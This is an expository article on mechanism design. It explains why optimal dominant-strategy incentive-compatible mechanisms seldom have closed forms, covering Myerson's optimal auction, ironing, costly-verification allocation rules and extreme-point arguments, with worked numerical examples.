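# Why optimal dominant-strategy incentive-compatible mechanisms often lack simple closed-form descriptions

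## What is a dominant-strategy mechanism, and what would a simple description of the best one be?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to make a decision when other people hold the relevant information. A seller does not know what each buyer would pay for a painting. A foundation awarding one grant does not know which applicant would use it best, though the applicants know a good deal about their own work and something about one another's. In both cases, somebody has to set a rule in advance for turning reports into an outcome, and people who know the rule may do better by lying. Under a dominant-strategy incentive-compatible rule, nobody gains by lying, whatever the others report.

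When one good is sold for money to buyers whose values are statistically independent, economists have a short formula for the best dominant-strategy mechanism. They usually have no such formula when there are several goods or when agents have information about each other, and several theorems suggest that lack of effort is not the reason. How much those theorems rule out depends on what counts as a simple description, which requires some exact definitions.

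### Designer, agents and types

The designer, who might be a seller, a foundation or a government office, chooses the rule. The agents, numbered 1 to n, report to the designer. Agent i's private information is called the agent's type, written tᵢ. The type profile t lists every agent's type, and t₋ᵢ lists the types of everyone except i. The designer does not know t but has a probability distribution over it.

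In an auction, a bidder's type is usually a single number, the most they would pay. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) assumes that these numbers are drawn independently, each from a distribution the seller knows. The grant problem needs a richer model, such as the one in *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2025). There, every agent wants the good, and the designer cares about uᵢ, the value to the designer of giving it to agent i. Nobody observes the uᵢ directly, but each agent's type provides information about all of them, so an applicant's type can be evidence of a rival's merit. The model therefore starts from a joint distribution of types and values, which can be the designer's own belief and which the agents need not share.

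A mechanism takes the reported types and returns an allocation and, where money is allowed, payments. For a single good, qᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i gets the good when the reported types are t, and pᵢ(t) is what agent i pays. The probabilities add up to at most 1, and the designer keeps the good with the remaining probability. Without money, the mechanism consists only of the qᵢ.

### Truth as the best reply to everything

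The standard first example is the second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of Brown University course notes, proves in two cases that bidding one's true value is best.

- If the highest rival bid is 7, every bid above 7 wins and costs exactly 7, for a gain of 3. Bidding 10 gets this gain, and a bid below 7 throws it away.
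- If the highest rival bid is 12, the only way to win is to bid above 12 and pay 12 for something worth 10. Bidding 10 loses the auction and costs nothing.

A tie changes nothing, since winning at a price equal to one's value is worth zero. A bidder's bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so bidding below her value can only make her lose when she would have profited from winning. If the winner paid her own bid instead, a bidder with value 10 facing a rival bid of 7 would gain 2 by bidding 8 and nothing by bidding 10.

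Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, DIC for short (computer scientists often write DSIC), states the same property for any mechanism. With one good and payments it is the inequality

tᵢ·qᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) ≥ tᵢ·qᵢ(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ) − pᵢ(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every true type tᵢ, every false report tᵢ′ and every t₋ᵢ. The left side is the payoff from the truth and the right side the payoff from the lie. With several goods, tᵢ and qᵢ become lists with one entry per good, and the product becomes a sum over goods.

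Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) is a weaker condition. It requires the inequality to hold only after each side is averaged over t₋ᵢ, using agent i's beliefs about the others and assuming that they report truthfully. A BIC mechanism may therefore reward a lie against some particular set of reports, provided that the lie does not benefit the agent on average. With three agents who each have three possible types, BIC imposes 18 inequalities, one for each combination of agent, true type and possible lie. DIC imposes each of them separately for all nine combinations of the other agents' types, which makes 162.

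Agents must also be willing to take part. Myerson required that each bidder's expected payoff from the auction be at least zero, which is what staying at home would bring. The version that usually goes with DIC is stricter. Lundy and Fu (2020), in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces*, required

tᵢ·qᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t) ≥ 0

at every type profile, so that no truthful agent regrets taking part even after seeing all the reports. The second-price auction passes, because an honest winner never pays more than her value.

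Without payments, if every agent wants the good whatever their type, DIC reduces to qᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) ≥ qᵢ(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ). Either type could be the true one, so the reverse inequality also holds and the two sides are equal. An agent's report therefore cannot affect their own chance of winning. The designer can use it only to help decide who wins among the others. Agents are willing to participate because they pay nothing and so cannot end up worse off.

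With a single agent, DIC and BIC are the same condition because there are no other reports to average over, as *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019) notes. Most of what economists know about selling several goods concerns one buyer, so those results also apply to DIC mechanisms. With two or more agents, the two conditions can lead to different revenue. *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (2016) gives an example with two buyers and two goods, where each buyer values each good at 1 or 2 with equal probability and the best BIC revenue exceeds the best DIC revenue by exactly 2%.

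### Why truthful mechanisms are enough

Real institutions seldom ask people for their types. They run ascending auctions, take nominations or post prices. But the revelation principle lets a designer consider only DIC mechanisms that ask for types, because these can achieve whatever any game in which agents play dominant strategies can achieve. Without the principle, the designer would have to search all conceivable games for the best rule, which looks hopeless because, as Myerson pointed out, nothing bounds the size or complexity of the strategies such a game could offer. In a background paper for that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credited the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and listed several researchers, including Myerson, who independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium.

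The proof works by building a new mechanism from the original game and the strategy each agent would play in it. The new mechanism asks agents for their types, plays each agent's original strategy for them, and returns the result. An agent who could gain by lying to it could also have gained in the original game by playing as some other type would, and by assumption no such gain existed. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) gives the example of an auction in which the winner pays twice the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid half their value. The truthful version asks for values, halves them, and charges the winner twice the second-highest half. This equals the second-highest value, so the truthful version is a second-price auction.

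So "the best mechanism" can mean the best function from type profiles to allocations and payments among those that satisfy a list of inequalities. The principle does not imply that this function will be easy to write down.

### The designer's problem as geometry

An optimal mechanism is one that maximises the designer's expected payoff, given the distribution, among the mechanisms allowed. For a seller to whom the goods are worth nothing unsold, the payoff is expected revenue, the average of p₁(t) + … + pₙ(t) over the distribution of types. For Niemeyer and Preusser's designer it is

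U(q) = Σₜ μ(t) Σᵢ qᵢ(t)·E[uᵢ | t],

where μ(t) is the probability of the profile t and E[uᵢ | t] is the expected value of giving the good to agent i when the types are t. Both expressions are linear in the mechanism: the probabilities and payments enter multiplied by fixed weights, never squared or multiplied by one another.

A mixture of two mechanisms M and N is λM + (1 − λ)N for some λ between 0 and 1. In effect, the designer tosses a weighted coin before anyone reports, then runs M with probability λ and N otherwise. By linearity, the mixture earns the same weighted average of what M and N earn. If M and N both satisfy an inequality of the kinds above, so does every mixture of them, so the set of allowed mechanisms is convex. Manelli and Vincent, in *Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, formulate the problem of a seller with several goods as maximising a linear function over a convex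 set.

Suppose, for example, that there are two agents and no money, and the designer ignores the reports, giving the good to agent 1 with probability a and to agent 2 with probability b. Since a + b can be at most 1, the possible pairs (a, b) form a triangle. Its corners are (0, 0), where the designer keeps the good, (1, 0), where agent 1 always gets it, and (0, 1), where agent 2 always gets it. The point (½, ½) is an equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but no corner is a mixture of other points. For instance, a mixture of two points can equal (1, 0) only if both have a = 1, because a cannot exceed 1, and (1, 0) is the only such point in the triangle.

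Corners are the simplest extreme points. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not a weighted average of two other members. If agent 1 is worth 0.6 to the designer and agent 2 is worth 0.2, the payoff 0.6a + 0.2b is highest at the corner (1, 0). If both are worth 0.6, every point on the edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is optimal, including the two corners. A designer looking for an optimal mechanism therefore needs to consider only extreme points.

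The triangle is misleading in one respect, because all its corners are deterministic mechanisms, which allocate with probability 0 or 1. Chance enters only through mixing them. When the designer uses the reports of three agents with three types each, a DIC mechanism without money consists of 27 numbers (nine for each agent, one for every combination of the others' types), so the set of mechanisms is a body in 27 dimensions. Some extreme points of such bodies have fractional coordinates. These points are stochastic mechanisms, which hold a lottery after the agents report, and choosing randomly among deterministic mechanisms beforehand cannot reproduce them.

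### What "simple" could mean

The plainest kind of simple description is a formula with few parameters. To sell one good to one buyer, the seller posts a price p and the buyer takes it or leaves it. The best p maximises p·(1 − F(p)), where F(p) is the probability that the buyer's value is at most p, and this price fully describes the mechanism. Myerson's formula for several bidders is almost as short. Problems without money can also have simple solutions. In a 2014 model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, cited by Niemeyer and Preusser, the designer can check agents' types at a cost, and the optimal mechanism is described by a cutoff and the name of one favoured agent.

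A DIC mechanism for a single buyer amounts to a menu of allocations and prices from which the buyer picks, so one measure of its complexity is the number of offers on the menu. A posted price is a menu with one offer. Hart and Nisan used this measure in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013) but conceded that it is "very crude". A long menu can have a short description, since a single line of algebra can generate a thousand prices. Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the mechanism, would avoid that problem, but menu size is much easier to work with.

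A description can also be simple in the sense that its form stays the same when the distribution changes. If buyers become richer, the best price changes, but the optimal mechanism is still a posted price. In *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening*, Lahr and Niemeyer (2024) attribute much of the success of mechanism design to predictions like this, which hold regardless of the model's parameters. Even without knowing the distribution, a designer knows what kind of rule to look for, and an observer can tell whether a given rule could be optimal.

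"Simple" can also mean that a fast procedure finds the optimum, even if nobody can describe the result in words. When there are finitely many possible types, the problem of selling several goods to one buyer is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. But "fast" is relative to the length of the input, which lists every type, and twenty goods with two possible values each already give more than a million types.

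A description can have one of these three properties without the others, so each needs its own test. Hart and Nisan (2012), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, insisted that the difficulty in their setting "is not computational", since one can compute the exact optimum and still not understand its structure or how it varies with the distribution. They suggested calling this "conceptual complexity". A fast procedure for finding the optimum therefore does not guarantee a formula. A description that keeps the same form across distributions is also of little use by itself. "Some extreme point of the set of DIC mechanisms" correctly describes an optimal mechanism for every distribution, but a designer learns almost nothing from it unless the extreme points are few or alike.

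A short formula and a fast procedure are more closely linked, at least in one direction. If two parameters determine the best mechanism, a computer can usually find it by trying all the combinations, which is how Niemeyer and Preusser interpret the example with the cutoff and the favoured agent. They also argue that where no fast procedure exists, no conceptually simple description can exist either. They acknowledge that mechanism design has no formal notion of conceptual complexity, and they defend computational complexity only as "arguably the best available proxy" for it.

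## When does the best mechanism have a short formula?

The best-known case is the sale of one good, for money, to bidders with independent values. Truth-telling requires infinitely many inequalities to hold, because a value can be any number in an interval. Myerson reduced them to one requirement, that a higher value never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. The seller can then eliminate payments from the problem and choose the winner at each type profile separately.

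### From truth-telling to virtual values

Fix what the rivals report. A bidder's chance of winning q(t) and her payment p(t) then depend only on her own report t, and honesty gives her S(t) = t·q(t) − p(t). Take two values s < t. A bidder with value t who reports s wins as often and pays as much as an honest s-bidder, but she values the good t − s more, so she gets S(s) + (t − s)·q(s). Under DIC this cannot exceed S(t). The same argument for an s-bidder who reports t gives the other half of

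(t − s)·q(s) ≤ S(t) − S(s) ≤ (t − s)·q(t).

So q(s) ≤ q(t), which is the monotonicity requirement. And when s is very close to t, the two bounds squeeze together, so S grows at the rate q(t). If the lowest possible value is 0, then S(t) = S(0) + ∫₀ᵗ q(x) dx, and the payment has to be

p(t) = t·q(t) − ∫₀ᵗ q(x) dx − S(0).

The seller sets S(0) = 0, the least that a bidder with value 0 will accept. If q jumps from 0 to 1 at some value z, the formula makes the winner pay z, the lowest value she could have reported and still won. In a second-price auction, z is the highest rival bid. Conversely, any increasing q becomes truthful once the seller adds these payments.

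Myerson required only BIC and so worked with averages over the rivals' reports, but his optimal auction is DIC. One corollary is his revenue-equivalence theorem. Two auctions that always pick the same winner and leave the lowest types equally well off earn the same expected revenue, even if their payment rules differ.

To find that revenue, let F(t) be the probability that the bidder's value is at most t, and f(t) the density, the slope of F. Averaging p(t) over the distribution and changing the order of integration gives

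E[p(t)] = E[q(t)·ψ(t)], where ψ(t) = t − (1 − F(t))/f(t).

Economists call ψ(t) the virtual value. If the seller slightly raises the chance of winning at value t, she can charge bidders at t for it, and their density is f(t). But bidders with higher values, a fraction 1 − F(t), could now gain more by reporting t, so she has to leave each of them that much more surplus, which the correction accounts for.

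Summed over bidders, expected revenue is the average of Σᵢ qᵢ(t)·ψᵢ(tᵢ). This expression contains no payments, so the seller maximizes it at each profile by giving the good to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeping it if every virtual value is negative. A seller who values the good herself compares the virtual values with her own value instead of with zero. If each ψᵢ is increasing, which Myerson called the regular case, raising a report never hurts a bidder's chance of winning. The rule is then monotone, hence truthful, and therefore optimal.

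### Two auctions worked out

Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0, 1]. Then F(t) = t and f(t) = 1, so ψ(t) = 2t − 1, which is positive above 1/2. Both bidders have the same increasing ψ, so the bidder with the higher value also has the higher virtual value. The optimal auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve (minimum) price of 1/2.

Without the reserve, expected revenue is the average of the lower value, which is 1/3. With probability 1/2, exactly one bidder is above 1/2, and the reserve makes her pay 1/2 instead of her rival's value, which averages 1/4. This raises expected revenue by 1/2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/8. With probability 1/4, both bidders are below 1/2, and the seller loses a sale that would have brought 1/6 on average. This lowers expected revenue by 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24. The reserve therefore raises expected revenue by 1/12, to 5/12.

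In Myerson's version, with values uniform between 0 and 100, the reserve is 50 for any number n of bidders. The seller fails to sell with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the good can stay with the seller, who has no use for it, even when a bidder would pay for it.

Now let the second bidder's value be uniform on [0, 2]. The virtual values are 2t₁ − 1 and 2t₂ − 2, so the second bidder wins only if her value is at least 1 and exceeds the first bidder's by more than 1/2. With values 0.8 and 1.2, the virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the first bidder wins although he values the good less. He pays 0.7, the lowest report at which his virtual value would still match hers. Myerson explains that handicapping the second bidder discourages her from reporting a much lower value when her true value may be as high as 2. The optimal auction's expected revenue is 31/48, about 0.65, compared with 5/12, about 0.42,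 in a plain second-price auction with these bidders.

The distribution F determines who wins, but once the allocation rule is fixed, the payment formula does not depend on F. A seller who misjudges F earns less than she could have, but her bidders still have no reason to lie about their values.

### Ironing

Virtual values do not always increase. Suppose a bidder's value t is uniform on [0, 1] with probability 4/5 and uniform on [1, 2] with probability 1/5. The virtual value is 2t − 5/4 below 1 and 2t − 2 above it, so it rises almost to 3/4, drops to 0 at t = 1, and rises again. A seller who chose the bidder with the highest virtual value would sell to a bidder with value 0.95 over one with value 1.1. The second bidder would then report 0.95, so the mechanism would not be truthful.

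Myerson's repair, which economists call ironing, flattens the virtual value around the drop. Myerson places each type t at position F(t), the fraction of types below it, and plots the running total of the virtual value against position. This curve is convex if the virtual value is increasing. Otherwise, he replaces it with the largest convex curve that lies on or below it. The slope of the new curve is the ironed virtual value, which is constant wherever the two curves differ because the new curve is straight there.

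In the example, the flat stretch runs from 7/8 to 5/4, at a height of 1/2. Myerson assumed a continuous density, but the method still works with the jump at 1. The height is the average of the original virtual values over the types in the stretch. Two thirds of those types lie below 1 and have an average virtual value of 5/8, and the other third lie above 1 and have an average of 1/4. Two bidders with values 0.9 and 1.2 now tie, so a coin toss decides the winner, who pays 7/8 under the payment formula. A bidder above 5/4 who meets a rival from the flat stretch wins for certain and pays 17/16.

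The proof that this is optimal compares revenue with the winner's average ironed virtual value. For any increasing allocation rule, the average ironed value is at least as large as revenue, and the two are equal if the rule treats types on the same flat stretch alike. Myerson's rule maximises the average ironed value and treats those types alike, so no other increasing rule earns more revenue.

The fair coin toss is unnecessary, because always awarding such ties to bidder 1, with suitably adjusted payments, earns exactly as much. Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, prove that with two bidders and independent values there is always an optimal deterministic DIC mechanism, even when the bidders' distributions differ.

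Ironing makes the formula longer but does not change the mechanism's form. The seller still computes one curve per bidder from that bidder's distribution and compares the curves' values at the bids. If all bidders have the same regular distribution, the reserve is the only number the seller has to compute in advance.

### A cutoff and a favoured agent

The rule with a cutoff and one favoured agent needs no payments. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) derives it for a designer who has one good to allocate and can check what agents report. Examples include a dean with one job slot for several departments and a government choosing a town for a new hospital. Agent i's type tᵢ is what the designer gains by giving them the good. Types are independent, and only agent i knows tᵢ. Checking agent i costs the designer cᵢ and reveals tᵢ perfectly.

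The optimal rule uses each agent's net value, which is their reported value minus the cost of checking them. If every other agent's net value is below the cutoff, the favoured agent gets the good and the designer checks nobody. Otherwise, the designer checks the agent with the highest net value and gives them the good if their report was true. Every optimal mechanism is a mixture of optimal rules of this kind, except for differences that don't affect each type's average chances of winning and being checked.

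The cutoff comes from a simple comparison. Suppose agent i is the favourite and the best of the others is worth v, net of the cost of a check. Handing the good to agent i unchecked yields E[tᵢ] on average. Asking agent i to compete, and checking the winner, yields the average of whichever is larger, tᵢ − cᵢ or v. The cutoff is the v at which the two are equal. One can find it by solving

∫ Fᵢ(τ) dτ = cᵢ, with the integral running from the lowest type up to xᵢ,

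for xᵢ and subtracting cᵢ. The favourite is the agent for whom xᵢ − cᵢ is largest.

If types are uniform on [0, 1], the left side is xᵢ²/2. With checking costs of 0.08 for agent 1 and 0.02 for agent 2, x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2. Subtracting the costs leaves 0.32 and 0.18, so the designer favours agent 1 with a cutoff of 0.32. Agent 1 gets the good without a check unless agent 2 reports a type above 0.34. Agents with higher checking costs make better favourites because the designer checks the favourite least often. Agents with better or less risky type distributions also make better favourites.

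The favoured agent can still be unlikely to get the good. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, agent 1 is costly to check and worth 1 on average, while agent 2 is almost free to check and has a type uniform on [0.99, 1.99]. Agent 1 is favoured, with a cutoff of 1, but gets the good only slightly more than 1% of the time.

Under this rule, no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The favourite's report matters only when another agent's report is above the cutoff, and in that case nobody can win without passing a check. The best BIC mechanism is therefore also the best dominant-strategy mechanism. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, later showed that the two requirements are equivalent in general in this setting, and gave a simpler proof that the threshold rule is optimal.

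Weaker forms of checking can also produce short rules. In *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017), a winner who made a false claim faces only a limited penalty. With many agents, the best rule puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds a fraction of those below it, and draws the winner at random.

### Two thresholds, and trade with a markup

*Allocating Common-Value Goods* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, studies mechanisms that use neither payments nor checks. A designer has enough identical goods for every agent, such as doses of a vaccine, and wants as many agents as possible to take one. The goods are either worth +1 to every agent or worth −1 to every agent, with equal probability. Each agent i has a private belief sᵢ, the probability she assigns to +1. Beliefs are correlated because they all concern the same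 fact.

Suppose there are two agents with beliefs uniform on [0, 1]. The optimal rule for agent 1 is as follows.

- Below 3/8, she gets nothing.
- Between 3/8 and 3/4, she gets the good if agent 2's belief is at least 1/4.
- Above 3/4, she gets it if the two beliefs add up to at least 1, which is exactly when the pooled evidence favours taking it.

A rule of this shape is optimal whenever the density of beliefs is symmetric around 1/2 and log-concave (its logarithm is concave), as with the uniform distribution and normal distributions centred at 1/2. A single parameter then determines both thresholds. The designer excludes pessimists because she could serve them only when the other agent is very confident. If she did, agents with middling beliefs would pretend to be pessimistic so that they got the good only when it was almost surely worth having. Compared with always following the pooled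 evidence, the rule raises agent 1's chance of getting the good from 50% to about 52.6%.

This rule is BIC, but honesty is not always best for an agent who has seen all the reports. Sato and Shirakawa show that when it must be, the optimal rule is to follow the pooled evidence at every profile. That rule is even shorter to describe, but less useful to a designer who wants high take-up.

Yang and Yang found a different two-threshold rule that does work when agents know one another's reports. Their designer decides whether to carry out a public project, can charge for it, and must cover its cost on average. An agent's value for the project may depend on the others' private signals, and the signals may be correlated in any way. The optimal rule combines the signals into a score. The project goes ahead if the score passes a high threshold, goes ahead with a fixed probability p if the score passes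 only a low one, and is otherwise abandoned.

This description specifies less than the auction formula does, because the score can be any increasing function of all the signals. In their proof, Yang and Yang use the optimal allocation rule itself as the score. They show that the optimum needs only one probability besides 0 and 1, but the boundaries between the three regions can be any curves that slope the right way. For an example with two agents and log-normal signals, they found the boundaries numerically, on a grid of 30 by 30 types.

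Yang and Yang's result on trade between one buyer and one seller is similar. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are private and independent, and the designer maximises a weighted sum of the two sides' payoffs without putting in money. For every pair of distributions and every set of weights, some mechanism of a kind they call markup-pooling is optimal. In such a mechanism, trade takes place if v is at least φ(c), where φ is an increasing markup function. If c falls in one particular interval, the designer first replaces it with one of the interval's two ends, chosen at random with fixed odds.

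Sometimes no pooling is necessary. If v and c are both uniform on [0, 1] and the designer weights all types equally, trade takes place whenever v exceeds c by at least 1/4. In general, earlier methods based on ironing showed only that the optimum might use many pooled rectangles of types, each with its own probability of trade. Yang and Yang reduced these to one rectangle with one probability. The form is the same for every distribution, which is progress, but someone still has to compute the whole function φ.

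### What the short formulas depend on

The auction formula needs each bidder's type to be a single number, in which case truth-telling requires only that the allocation be monotone in that number. With several goods, a buyer's type is a list of values, and Yang and Yang point out that monotonicity no longer characterises the truthful allocations. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2017) note in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* that even with one buyer, the case of two goods had remained poorly understood after decades of research.

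It also requires the bidders' values to be independent. Myerson gave an example without independence, in which two bidders each value the good at 10 or 100. Both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and otherwise they differ. The seller can sell to a bidder with the highest reported value, at that value, provided that anyone who reports 10 also accepts a side bet. That bidder pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival reports 10. The bet is worth nothing on average to an honest low bidder. A high bidder posing as low faces a high rival twice as often as a low one, so he expects to lose 15 on the bet, which cancels his expected gain from the lower price. The seller therefore collects the full value of the good to the highest bidder, which is 70 on average.

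That auction is BIC but not DIC, because a high bidder who knew that his rival had reported 10 would gain 60 by lying. Myerson found that if the seller may never pay the bidders, she can earn at most 66⅔. She earns this by selling to a high bidder for 100 and keeping the good when both bidders are low, and this rule is DIC.

Requiring DIC therefore eliminates the side bets, but the original formula still fails for some correlated distributions. The F and f in a bidder's virtual value must now be conditional on the rivals' reports. When a bidder raises her own report, she may raise a rival's virtual value by more than her own. Choosing the highest virtual value at each profile may then break monotonicity, in which case the seller can no longer treat the profiles one at a time.

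Payments let an agent's own report affect her chance of winning. Ben-Porath and colleagues' designer achieves this with checks instead. In Sato and Shirakawa's model, it is possible because an agent who is unsure whether she wants the good has a reason to report truthfully. The best mechanism in their model has a short formula even without payments or independence. But their model is special in that there is enough of the good for everybody, which lets the designer solve for each agent separately. Sato and Shirakawa write that when the goods are scarce at every profile, the problem becomes substantially harder and their method fails.

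When a single good is allocated without payments or checks on reports, and every agent is known to want it, DIC makes each agent's chance of winning independent of her own report. If information is also independent across agents, the other agents' reports reveal nothing about her merit, and the optimal mechanism is the shortest of all. It ignores every report and gives the good to whoever looks best in advance, or to nobody if no one is worth it. Reports become useful only once agents know something about one another. Niemeyer and Preusser observe that earlier research without payments kept types independent, while research on correlated types relied on payments.

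## Why is the best mechanism sought among extreme points?

Myerson found the optimal auction by rewriting expected revenue so that the best choice at each type profile was obvious. Another method uses the geometry of the set of truthful mechanisms. It yields the posted price for one good and one buyer without ironing, and economists can also try it on problems that have no virtual-value formula.

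### Why mixing mechanisms never helps

Suppose one buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1]. A price of 1/4 sells with probability 3/4 and earns 3/16 on average, while a price of 1/2 earns 1/4. A seller who tosses a fair coin between the two prices earns the average, 7/32, so she does better by always charging 1/2. When the payoff is linear, no mixture of mechanisms does better than the best mechanism in it, because the mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the individual payoffs.

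To confine the search to extreme points, the designer also needs to know that every other mechanism is a mixture of them. When a mechanism consists of finitely many numbers, this follows from two classical theorems, by Minkowski and Carathéodory, which Henrion, Kružík and Weis (2026), in *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem*, restate. Together they imply that every point of a compact convex set of dimension k is a mixture of at most k + 1 extreme points. (Compact here means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary.)

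Any optimal mechanism can be written as a mixture of extreme mechanisms. None of these can earn more than the optimum, and their average earnings equal the optimum, so each earns exactly that much. An optimal mechanism is therefore either extreme or a mixture of extreme mechanisms that are also optimal.

Without compactness, there may be no best mechanism. For example, if a law allowed only prices below 1, and the buyer would certainly pay 1, the seller could improve on any legal price by raising it slightly.

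When values can be any number in an interval, a mechanism is a function and the set of mechanisms has infinitely many dimensions. A continuous linear objective on a compact convex set attains its maximum at an extreme point. This general rule is Bauer's maximum principle, which Bauch, Nendel and Sgarabottolo (2026) cite in *Extreme points of sets of probability measures and φ-divergences*. Continuity means that nearly identical mechanisms earn nearly identical payoffs. Lahr and Niemeyer measure the distance between two mechanisms by how much their allocations differ on average over types. They prove that the set of truthful mechanisms for a single agent is compact under this distance if we ignore differences confined to a negligible set of types, such as the one type that is exactly indifferent about buying.

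### From single jumps to posted prices

With one good and one buyer, expected revenue is the average of q(t)·ψ(t), where q(t) is the probability that a buyer with value t wins. This average is linear in q, so the seller maximises a linear objective over the increasing functions from values to [0, 1], which form a convex and compact set.

To find its extreme points, take any increasing q and write

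q = ½·q² + ½·(2q − q²).

Both q² and 2q − q² are increasing and lie between 0 and 1. They differ from q wherever q is strictly between 0 and 1, so a rule that gives a non-negligible set of types such a probability is a mixture of two other truthful rules, and so it is not extreme. Conversely, a rule that uses only the probabilities 0 and 1 is extreme, because an average of two probabilities is 0 only if both are 0, and 1 only if both are 1.

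An increasing function that takes only the values 0 and 1 jumps once, at some value p. Under the payment formula, the winner then pays p, so the mechanism is a posted price. Never selling and always giving the good away are the limiting cases. Yang and Yang trace this description of the extreme increasing functions to a 1954 theorem of Choquet's and credit Manelli and Vincent with showing that it immediately implies that a posted price is optimal.

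The argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so a seller who faces only one buyer from the ironing example does not need ironing. A posted price is optimal, and maximising p·(1 − F(p)) gives a price of 5/8 and revenue of 5/16.

But the argument needs linearity. In *Optimal Selling With Risk-Averse Agents*, Siedner (2020) studies the same sale with risk-averse buyers and finds that the best mechanism offers a continuum of lotteries. The buyers who get the good for certain are still exactly those who would have bought it at the risk-neutral price.

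Some extreme point is still optimal when the objective is convex rather than linear, because the value of a mixture is then at most the average of the values of the mechanisms being mixed. Yang and Yang use this for auctions in which bidders can invest in raising their own values. *Reduced Forms* (2026) applies the method to auctions with asymmetric bidders where revenue depends nonlinearly on the chances of winning, although its solution for the optimal auction also requires a regularity condition.

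### Gradual rules as random prices

A seller could instead let the buyer's chance of getting the good rise gradually, say with q(t) = t. By the payment formula, the buyer then pays t²/2, so she in effect faces an infinite menu on which a chance q of getting the good costs q²/2. The seller can reproduce this mechanism by drawing a price uniformly at random from [0, 1] and posting it. A buyer with value t buys if the price is at most t, which has probability t, and her average payment is ∫₀ᵗ p dp = t²/2.

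For any increasing q, the seller can likewise draw the price from a distribution that puts probability q(t) on prices of at most t. If q never reaches 1, she withholds the good from everyone with the remaining probability. This decomposition is an instance of Choquet's theorem, which extends Minkowski's theorem to infinitely many dimensions by allowing mixtures of infinitely many extreme points. If the buyer's value and the price are both uniform on [0, 1], the seller earns the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6, compared with 1/4 from a fixed price of 1/2.

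A seller may still be indifferent between a fixed price and a random one. Suppose the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/(4p) for every p between 1/4 and 1. Then every price in that range earns 1/4 in expectation, and so does any random choice among them. A seller who randomises is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, though a fixed price would earn her just as much.

### Menu items and constraints

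A posted price gives the buyer a menu of two items, which are taking nothing and paying p for the good. Lahr and Niemeyer prove that extreme mechanisms also have short menus in other problems with a single agent and a one-dimensional type, where an allocation is a point in a polygon. The point's two coordinates might be the chance of getting the good and the payment, or the probabilities of two out of three alternatives. The menu never has more items than the polygon has sides, which is the number of constraints defining the feasible allocations.

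The coin toss between prices of 1/4 and 1/2 shows why it is hard for an extreme menu to include extra items. The coin toss is equivalent to a menu of three options: nothing, half a chance of the good for 1/8, and the good for certain for 3/8. Buyers with values below 1/4 take nothing, those between 1/4 and 1/2 take the half chance, and the rest take the good for certain. Suppose the seller replaces the half chance with a chance c that costs c/4, and charges 1/2 − c/4 for certainty. The same buyers choose the corresponding options whatever c is. The seller can therefore raise or lower c by the same small amount, and the original menu is the average of the two results, so it is not extreme. She runs into a constraint only when c reaches 0 or 1, where the menu reduces to one of the two posted prices. Roughly speaking, each additional item needs a constraint that keeps it from being adjusted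 in this way, and the number of sides of the polygon limits how many such constraints there are.

The bound is exact if the agent could have any linear preference over the polygon, because letting each type choose its favourite corner is then an extreme mechanism with as many items as the polygon has sides. For one good sold for money, the polygon is a rectangle, since the chance of getting the good lies between 0 and 1 and the payment between 0 and some upper limit. The bound is therefore four items, but because every buyer prefers a higher chance and a lower payment, extreme mechanisms use at most two if the payment limit exceeds every buyer's possible value for the good.

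The theorem also covers problems without payments. Lotteries over three alternatives form a triangle, so an extreme mechanism has at most three menu items. Lahr and Niemeyer show that it either imposes one alternative or lets the agent rule out any one alternative of her choice. For example, with alternatives A, B and C, the menu could offer A for certain or a coin toss between B and C. They also consider a proposer who always has the same favourite and an agent who can insist on the status quo, which the proposer likes least. If the proposer has a unique best menu, that menu contains the status quo, the proposer's favourite and at most one other option.

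### What a budget adds

Designers often face further limits on the mechanism as a whole, such as a budget or a capacity. A theorem Winkler published in 1988 shows that if there are k such limits and all are linear, every extreme point of the remaining set is a mixture of at most k + 1 extreme points of the original set.

The case k = 1 is like slicing a cube with a plane. Each corner of the slice lies on an edge of the cube, so it is a mixture of the two corners at the ends of that edge. The short proof by Henrion and colleagues generalises this. Let x be an extreme point of the constrained set, and consider the smallest face of the original set that contains x. If this face had more than k dimensions, it would contain a line segment through x along which none of the k constrained quantities changed. Then x would lie midway between two other allowed points, which is impossible for an extreme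 point. The face therefore has at most k dimensions, and by Carathéodory's theorem x is a mixture of at most k + 1 of the face's extreme points.

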